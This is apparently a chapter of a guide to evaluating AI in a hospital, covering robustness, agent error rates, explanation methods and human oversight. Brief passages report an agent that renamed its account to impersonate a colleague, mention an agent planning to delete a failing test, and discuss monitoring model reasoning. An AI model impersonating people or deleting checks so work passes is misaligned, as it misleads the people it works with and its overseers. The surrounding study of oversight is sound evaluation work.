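The test strategy should state before the attack starts how long the testers have, what they may access and what counts as success. Testers with access to the model's internals can usually find weaknesses that outsiders would miss. The results shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because attackers don't choose their cases at random. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a real attacker would repeat one of the 10, so the risk is not 1%. The time and skill needed for the first success are more useful to record.

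### Repeated and reworded inputs

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 language models, running each task five times. They switched off random word choice where the provider allowed it, but the agents still often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Even without that randomness, small differences in how busy servers carry out the calculations can change an answer. A hospital that rents a model online therefore can't assume that switching off random word choice will make the model's answers repeatable.

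The researchers also injected faults into the agents' tools, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most agents coped well with the faults and new formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The good results on faults are only partly reassuring, because the tests covered only some of what can go wrong in use. If a system takes instructions from staff, the hospital can collect the ways different nurses phrase the same request and test them all.

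In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still answer correctly when a question is repeated and slightly changed. They wrote 136 sets of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they answered all four versions correctly four times each in an average of only 86% of the sets.

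The 86% figure does not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. It also does not show that people are more reliable than models. People were right 91% of the time on one try at the original version of each question, which is worse than the best models, and Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to answer 16 times.

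On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can help with questions the model sometimes gets right, but not with those it always gets wrong. Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question, so adding a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

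Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A hospital that wants a model to read scanned charts should therefore test that task separately, even if the model reasons well about text.

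### Averages and worst cases

An average-case measure weights each condition by how often it occurs. If blood results are four hours late for 5% of patients and on time for the rest, the alarm's average sensitivity is 0.95 × 79% + 0.05 × 68%, or 78%. This is above the overall pass mark of 75%, so the average almost completely hides the failure when results are late. A worst-case measure is the lowest result, here 68%.

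The average is the better guide to how many patients the alarm will miss in a year. The worst case matters more when failures happen at the same time, because a slow laboratory affects every patient on the ward on the same night, often when the nurses are busiest. An average can also hide rare but severe failures, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

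A worst case is meaningful only within a stated range of conditions, because any alarm would miss every patient if it received no readings at all. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) specifies a set of possible future changes in advance, then trains a clinical model to perform as well as possible under the worst of them.

The lowest of many results is also likely to be low by chance. If the hospital divided its 900 deteriorating patients evenly among 20 conditions that made no difference to the alarm, each result would come from only 45 patients, so the lowest would typically be around 68%. The result for late blood tests is much stronger evidence because it uses all 900 patients.

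### How errors compound in AI agents

Suppose the hospital tries out an AI agent that arranges follow-up care in 20 steps, including reading the notes, finding an appointment and writing to the patient. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the chance that the whole task succeeds is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The agent fails on nearly one patient in five. On a 69-step task, it would fail more often than it succeeds. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. The IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed worried about errors building up this way.

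*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time by assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would complete 99% of tasks only if they took a person about 52 seconds or less. The essay does not claim that the risk is exactly constant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that real agents depart from the pattern in both directions.

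Errors may cluster rather than occur independently, which affects how many runs succeed. In 100 runs of 20 steps, a 1% error rate means 20 errors. If each falls in a different run, 80 runs succeed, but if all 20 fall in the same run, 99 succeed. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked tasks involving requests to simulated online services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the longest chains, but it completed 73%.

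Part of that difference comes from the grading, which checked the final result and only the earlier steps it depended on. The rest may come from clustering, since a model that handled the early tasks in a simulated service tended to handle the later ones too.

Clustering cannot explain results far below 82% in the hospital's example, because 20 errors can cause at most 20 of the 100 runs to fail. For success to fall further, the average step must become less reliable in long tasks, perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a possible case. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, which predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The average for all ten models fell much less, from 76% to 51%, so such a sharp drop is not a general rule.

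The assumption that agents never recover from errors can also be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to illustrate why recovery matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of making one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, about 60% survive.

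The probabilities are invented, but Wang and colleagues also examined 95 real runs that had failed. In 72% of them, the agent received evidence of its mistake before the run ended, and it usually did not act on it. One agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample included only failures, so it does not show how often agents recover.

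The hospital should therefore measure how often its agent completes whole tasks instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps. It can test recovery by introducing a mistake, such as another patient's number at step five, and checking whether the agent notices before it sends the letter. Shortening the task also helps, since multiplying the rates for five steps at 99% gives 95%.

### Can a list of conditions ever be complete?

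Every test described so far requires someone to name a condition first, and the next failure may come from one that nobody named. Before March 2023, few people would have listed a new LDH kit as a threat to a model that predicts hospital admissions. On this view, passing a robustness test shows only that the system withstood the conditions the testers thought of.

Engineers can prepare for changes in conditions without listing every possible change. They state the conditions in which the system has passed its tests, make it stop outside them, and give people a safe alternative. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recommends supervising a model in operation because no robustness analysis gives complete guarantees. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* advises testers to push a system outside its limits deliberately and check that it hands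 over to a person. It also suggests measuring how long a complete shutdown takes.

The fault-injection results suggest a two-hour limit for the hospital. If a patient's blood results are later than that, the screen shows "no score" and the nurse uses the existing chart. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the cause is a broken analyser, a strike or a flood, so one limit covers many conditions that nobody listed. The fallback also needs a test, which the hospital can run on the same 900 patients. The fallback is worth using only if the chart catches more patients than the alarm does with late results.

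Limits have drawbacks. If results are late every Friday night, the alarm will be off when the ward may need it most. Nurses who rarely use the chart may also forget how to use it, a loss of skill that the UK framework warns about.

The reply works only for conditions that the system can recognise. A missing result is easy to detect, but the new LDH kit produced values that could each have come from an ordinary patient, so a limit on single readings would not have stopped the model. Monitoring found the change only after it had affected many patients' results. The objection still holds for changes like this, and the hospital needs a safeguard that works even when nobody has noticed a problem. The nurses' regular rounds are one such safeguard, because they take place whether or not the alarm is working.

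## Transparency: testing records, disclosures and explanations

When the alarm rings, a nurse needs to know what triggered it so they can check the right thing first. The hospital's transparency criterion covers only this need. But a patient may want to know whether software is calculating a score at all, a buyer wants to know which patients the model learned from, and an investigator looking into a death wants to know what the alarm showed at a specific time. People call all of these "transparency", and a system can fully provide one without the others.

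### Four kinds of transparency

| Kind | Who needs it | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable records | Investigators and auditors | Reconstruct past alarms from the log | The log has the score but not the readings behind it |
| Disclosure | Patients and their families | Ask people what they understood | Patients think the alarm watches them constantly |
| Documentation of the system | Buyers and testers | Answer a fixed set of questions from the document alone | The document gives no results by group |
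| Explanation of a single decision | The person who acts on it | Compare it with the model's behaviour, then try it on users | The screen names blood pressure when a blood result raised the score |

Traceable records let someone work out afterwards what a system did. The Australian Government requires its agencies to test that a system logs warnings, errors and every relevant change, with the time, the version and the person who made the change. The hospital can test its log by picking 20 old alarms at random and asking someone who was not there to reconstruct each one. The alarm is a locked system, so running the logged readings through the logged version should reproduce the score exactly. Without the readings, nobody can tell whether a wrong score came from the model or from a blood result filed under another patient's name. A language model may answer differently on a second run, so its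 log has to include the answer as well as everything the model received.

Disclosure means telling people that a system affects them and what it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, argues that patients need a plain account of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and that they should know which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the clinician's recommendation. Even an accurate leaflet can leave patients with the wrong idea. If they conclude from it that the alarm will detect any problem, they may not press the call button when they feel worse, although the alarm scores them only once an hour. The hospital can find this out only by asking patients who have read the leaflet.

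Documentation describes the system as a whole. A common form is the model card, a short summary of what a model is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and for whom, and where it should not be used. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, includes an example. The hospital can test a card by asking a statistician to use it to answer questions fixed in advance, such as which event counted as deterioration and what care the patients in the training records were receiving. Asking about care would have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model. Even a complete card can be out of date, so the statistician should also check that it describes the version on sale.

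A nurse can't learn from testing records or disclosures why an alarm is ringing for a particular patient. Unless the model is simple enough to understand directly, the nurse needs a separate explanation of that decision, and nobody has a list of correct explanations to test it against.

### How Shapley values divide a score

Many explanations rank a model's inputs by how much each contributed to a prediction. Shapley values are a common way to calculate these contributions. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team members, and the amount to divide is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline, the model's average prediction.

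Suppose the model used only heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is short of oxygen. Both are high for one patient.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither reading | 10% |
| Heart rate only | 25% |
| Lactate only | 20% |
| Both | 45% |

Together, the readings raise the risk by 35 percentage points. How much of that belongs to heart rate depends on the order in which the model receives them. If heart rate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 25%, or 15 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 20% to 45%, or 25 points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

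heart rate: (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points

lactate: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

The credits always add up to the whole difference. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. Three inputs have six orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) explained models with 47 inputs that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by truck and ship. For each shipment, the study sampled 400 combinations of inputs and filled in the remaining inputs with values from 25 reference cases, so a single explanation took 10,000 runs of the model.

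The nurse can learn from the credits that heart rate raised this patient's score more than lactate did, but not how the two readings interact. Separately, they add 15 and 10 points. Another 10 points appear only when both are high, and the Shapley method gives half of these to each reading, so the credits are 20 and 15. A second model, with no interaction, predicts 30% with heart rate alone, 25% with lactate alone and 45% with both. Its credits are also 20 and 15. But if the heart rate returns to normal (and a normal reading has the same effect as none), the first model's prediction falls to 20% and the second's only to 25%.

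Shapley values can give no credit to a reading that matters. Suppose a normal heart rate alone lowers the predicted risk from 10% to 5%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 25%, because a heart that does not speed up when blood pressure falls can be a bad sign. Heart rate lowers the risk by 5 points if it is added first and raises it by 5 if it is added second, so its credit, the average of the two, is zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give no credit to a relevant input and some credit to an irrelevant one.

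Calculating the risk from "heart rate only" is also difficult because the model still needs a value for lactate. The program fills the gap with values from other patients, and the credits depend on which patients it uses. Suppose the record contains two heart rates that always agree, one from a monitor and one from a nurse. The model uses only the monitor's, which raises the risk from 10% to 30%. If the program fills gaps from patients with similar readings, the nurse's figure is as informative as the monitor's and earns 10 of the 20 points of credit, although the model ignores it. Filling gaps from random patients avoids this, but it creates imaginary patients whose two heart rates disagree, and a model that used both could give them meaningless scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue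 that solutions to the mathematical problems of Shapley values introduce further complications, such as the need to reason about causes.

The credits also don't show what would help the patient. A drug that slows the heart would lower the score without treating the infection that made the heart race.

### Does the explanation reflect the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the output, and useful if people decide better with it than without it. (This is not the faithfulness to source documents that testers measure in language models.)

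People are bad at judging by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced the trained numbers in image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned was left. Faithful heatmaps should have changed a great deal, but those from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. These methods also failed a second test, which compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. Their heatmaps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any model.

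Failing such a test does not always rule out a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A hospital that wants heatmaps on its scans should therefore ask the provider to run the randomisation test on the kind of scans it uses.

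Explanation methods also disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan according to one method and towards granting it according to another. The researchers also surveyed 24 data scientists about how to resolve these conflicts. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

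More recent work suggests that the popular methods for tabular data do identify inputs that affect a model's predictions. Balfaqih and Arief tested SHAP, the usual program for estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. When they replaced the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with average values, the predicted probability moved by 18 points. It moved by 16 points with LIME's top five and by only 5 with five random inputs. An average is not a possible value for a yes-or-no input, such as whether a shipment is going to Nigeria, so they repeated the test with values from real shipments and found about the same gap between top-ranked and random inputs.

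But the six models they trained differed in which inputs mattered most, although their accuracies were all between 83% and 87%. On average, two models shared about three of their top five inputs, and the least similar pair shared one. A faithful explanation of one model can therefore be a poor guide to why shipments go by air. Similarly, the next version of the hospital's alarm may catch just as many patients but give nurses different reasons, so the transparency test needs repeating after an update.

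The faithfulness of explanations also varies with the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time on models of Californian house prices. On models that rate wine from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Blood results are often correlated too, so the alarm may resemble the wine models more than the house-price models in this respect.

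SHAP performed worse inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared its scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and had no reliable relation to their direction. Direction matters most to someone who wants to know why a model advised against a loan.

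Asking doctors whether an explanation matches their medical experience mostly tests the model, not the explanation. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians liked SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their experience, though one did not know what a SHAP value was. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a comparison of models that predict deaths in intensive care, in which SHAP rankings frequently contradicted clinical knowledge. The fault could be in the explanations or in the models, because a faithful explanation will look absurd if the model has learned something absurd, as the pneumonia model did about asthma.

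### Does the explanation help anyone?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. Each then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

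| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy the clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The study does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

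Heatmaps can reveal a model's bias without being useful to the clinicians who see them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The heatmaps might be more useful to a tester before launch, who has time to compare hundreds of them and is looking for this kind of shortcut.

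Newer results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Predictions from an AI model raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

Written explanations did better in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The experiment randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all received the same 20 cases. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, now an old model, were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

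Part of that gain may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without. The results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every version or wrong in every version, the reasoning made no significant difference. They note that this comparison drops the cases where AI support had more influence on the radiologists, so it may understate the benefit.

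The reasoning gave little protection against wrong advice. Radiologists who read it adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the plain version. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did much worse, accepting a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no protection in an experiment with visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation, though the study was too small to exclude a moderate effect.

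More convincing explanations do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations designed to persuade. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* had somewhat more encouraging findings. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice.

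*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences. It measures the value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and applies this measure to two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but made little difference when people judged the sentiment of a text, because the sentiment explanations contained hardly anything readers had not already noticed. By the same reasoning, an explanation such as "heart rate 130" does little for a nurse standing next to the monitor, while "lactate has doubled since this morning" may direct the nurse to a result nobody had opened.

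An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Suppose the alarm's screen always advised nurses to check blood pressure, breathing and the latest blood results, whatever had raised the score. Nurses might well find more sick patients, but they would learn nothing about the model. To detect this, the hospital can borrow a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which showed doctors shuffled explanations in ten cases without telling them. If nurses working through past cases do just as well with shuffled explanations as with the real ones, the benefit does not come from information about the model.

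### Reasons written by a language model

A language model generates an explanation of its answer as it generates any other text, piece by piece, each time calculating what should follow everything it has received and written so far. If a doctor asks why a discharge summary recommends a heart scan, the model generates text that fits the notes and the recommendation. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the calculations that produced the recommendation, though its fluent prose makes it easy to mistake for a record of them.

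Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is better evidence, because the answer can depend on the written steps. But the answer can also depend on information in the notes that doesn't appear in those steps.

The hospital can look for such hidden causes by changing one detail in the input. Suppose it runs 200 past cases twice, and the second time it adds a line stating that a senior consultant suspects heart failure. In 40 cases, the model's diagnosis changes to heart failure. If the written reasoning mentions the consultant in only 10 of the 40, it probably omits the deciding factor in the other 30. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the hospital also has to count how often the diagnosis changes without the extra line. The hospital can also alter one step of the written reasoning, for example by changing a normal blood result to an abnormal one, and let the model continue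 from there. If the model's conclusions stay the same in case after case, they probably did not depend on that step.

Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than of its absence. An agent's plan to delete a failing test is a good reason to stop it, but an innocent-looking plan does not prove that the agent is behaving well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safeguards, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor reasoning may easily be lost. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor, including their visible reasoning, are weakening.

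### Testing whether nurses understand the alarm

Researchers often don't check whether staff understand the explanations they see, which is the question in the hospital's criterion. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that had checked this. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their shift schedules, but nobody tested whether the nurses understood them correctly.

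The hospital's criterion is that nurses can identify what an alarm relied on in 9 of 10 cases. The alarm's screen shows the reading with the largest Shapley value, but the hospital should not use the screen as the answer key, because the explanation could be wrong even if nurses understand it. Instead, the statistician takes each alarm in the test, sets one reading at a time to a normal value and reruns the model. The correct answer is the reading whose change lowers the score most. In the example with two readings, that is heart rate, which lowers the risk by 25 points, compared with 20 for lactate. If the screen shows a different reading, a nurse who repeats it gets the answer wrong. The test can therefore fail because the explanation is unfaithful or because nurses misread it.

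The Australian Government asks for diverse test subjects who are representative of the people who will use the output. The hospital recruits 40 nurses from day and night shifts, including ten agency nurses who work there only occasionally. Each nurse sees ten real alarms on the usual screen and has 30 seconds to name the reading that did most to set each one off. The statistician picks the alarms so that pulse, blood pressure and three blood results are each the correct answer twice. This closes the loophole in the original criterion, because a nurse who always answers "blood pressure" now scores two out of ten.

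The nurses answer correctly in 376 of 400 cases, or 94%. Ten answers from the same nurse are not independent, so the statistician works with the nurses' individual scores. These average 9.4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.9 / √40, or about 0.28. The 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 97%, so its lower end meets the criterion.

The agency nurses did worse than the average, though. They got only 86 of 100 right, while the hospital's own nurses got 290 of 300, or 97%. The alarm still passes, because the criterion applies to all nurses together, but the hospital now knows that the agency nurses need either training or a clearer screen. If they mostly work nights, the staff who understand the alarm least will be on duty when there are fewest colleagues to ask.

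The criterion also does not cover what nurses do when an explanation looks wrong. Researchers in Australia studied such cases in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They showed clinicians accurate warnings from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations that were correct to varying degrees, partly to make sure that a poor explanation would not lead anyone to dismiss a correct warning. The hospital could add two accurate alarms with poor explanations to its own test and ask nurses what they would do next. If the screen gives blood pressure as the reason but the patient's blood pressure is normal, the nurse should distrust the explanation but still examine the patient.

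## Human oversight: testing people and system together

A nurse who understands why the alarm rang may still be busy with another patient, or may have stopped hurrying after a week of false alarms. Organisations often call a system safe because it has a "human in the loop", a person who can check or override what it does. Whether that person prevents harm depends on several conditions, each of which the hospital can test.

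### What effective oversight requires

Oversight is effective when the person notices that the system is wrong, has the knowledge, time and authority to correct it, and does so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition, based on what a person needs to reduce a risk: causal power (the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk).

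Errors are hard to notice when the system gives no output to check. A nurse who checks alerts can find the false alarms but not the missed patients. A bank clerk who reviews the loans a model rejects will never see the ones it wrongly approves.

Overseers need knowledge that comes from outside the system. The nurse can examine the patient, but a benefits officer who sees only a fraud score and the data behind it can do little except agree. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Overseers also need enough time. An officer who has to review 300 flagged claims in a 7.5-hour working day has 90 seconds for each.

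Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A night nurse's ability to call the doctor is also a pseudo-option if the doctor comes only when the old scoring chart is high too. The authority a person needs depends on the use. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need the ability to disregard the system's recommendation.

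Even a person with all of this may fail to act. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, even though nobody has been careless. Incentives can also weaken oversight, for example if a clerk's bonus depends on how many files they close. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work motivating, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing it badly.

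Small failures add up. If a reviewer notices 95% of errors, and each of the other four conditions holds in 95% of the remaining cases, the reviewer corrects only 77% of errors (0.95⁵).

Some of these conditions are easy to check directly. *Test for specified behaviour* requires Australian government agencies to test whether people can control a system. The hospital could time how long a night nurse takes to switch off the alarm and go back to the chart when asked without warning.

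### How many patients the nurses and the alarm catch

To test its oversight criterion, the hospital has nurses work through simulated shifts based on past admissions. They act in time on 90% of the true alarms. In the test on 10,000 admissions, the alarm rang for 1,620 patients, 910 of them falsely. If nurses act in time on 90% of the 710 true alarms, nurses and alarm together catch 639 of the 900 patients who deteriorated, or 71%, compared with 79% for the alarm alone.

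The hospital would not do better without nurses, because an alarm helps a patient only if someone responds to it. The 79% is the most that responding to alarms could achieve, and the hospital loses eight percentage points of it between the alarm and the response at the bedside.

The measured figure meets the hospital's pass mark of 70%, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (68% to 74%) does not. Nurses also have little room to get slower, since a response rate of 88% would bring even the measured figure below 70%.

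The 71% leaves out patients whom nurses find on their rounds. If rounds found 18 of the remaining 261, the lower end of the interval would reach 70% too. The simulation can't show whether rounds would find that many, because it covers only responses to alarms, and nurses may do shorter rounds once they have the alarm.

How nurses respond to false alarms also matters. Nurses who act on 90% of all alarms, whether true or false, catch 639 patients and respond to 819 false alarms. Nurses who act on 90% of the true alarms but only half of the false ones catch the same 639 patients and respond to 455 false alarms. The second group is better at telling true alarms from false ones, but a test that recorded only the overall response rate would make them look worse because they respond to fewer alarms.

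Nurses' responses can also add to the alarm's unfairness. Suppose nurses acted on 90% of true alarms in group A but only 80% in group B, where most alarms are false. Nurses and the alarm together would then catch 72% of the deteriorating patients in group A and 56% in group B, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for the alarm alone.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. It might lead a ward nurse to walk past a pale, sweating patient because the alarm is quiet. Alarm fatigue occurs when people gradually respond less to alarms because they hear too many, especially false ones. It might lead the same nurse to ignore the alarm when it rings.

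Both habits are understandable, because 56% of the alarm's alerts are false and only about 2% of the patients it does not flag deteriorate (190 of 8,380). Telling nurses to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help for long.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

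The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how any real product performs. It also does not show how radiologists behave when errors are much rarer than 12 in 40, and radiologists might be less prepared for such rare errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than without AI. Training may protect people from being misled, but the evidence is thin. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among the more advanced of 20 trainee radiologists, but the trainees worked from written descriptions rather than images.

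The hospital can test for automation bias by including patients who deteriorate while the alarm stays silent. If nurses with the alarm find fewer of these patients than nurses without it, they are taking its silence to mean that a patient is stable. Alarm fatigue takes longer to detect, because it may not appear until nurses have worked with the alarm for weeks.

### When people make the AI's answers worse

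Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, the largest collection of evidence on people working with AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI on its own, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

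The analysis included only generative AI, so it would have excluded an alarm like the hospital's. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in this earlier analysis, a person and an AI working together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

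A short calculation shows why a strong AI system is hard to improve on. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, s the share of its right answers that a reviewer spoils, and f the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer fixes:

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

A reviewer and an AI together beat the AI alone only if f / s is greater than a / (1 − a), where f is the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong answer, s is the chance that they spoil a right one, and a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who spoils just 2% of right answers would then have to fix 38% of the wrong ones to break even. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often buy AI to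 avoid human mistakes, then ask the same humans to supervise it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

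Oversight worked better in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements. The cardiologists, who were checking claims in their own field, usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. But the trial did not test AMIE alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved on it.

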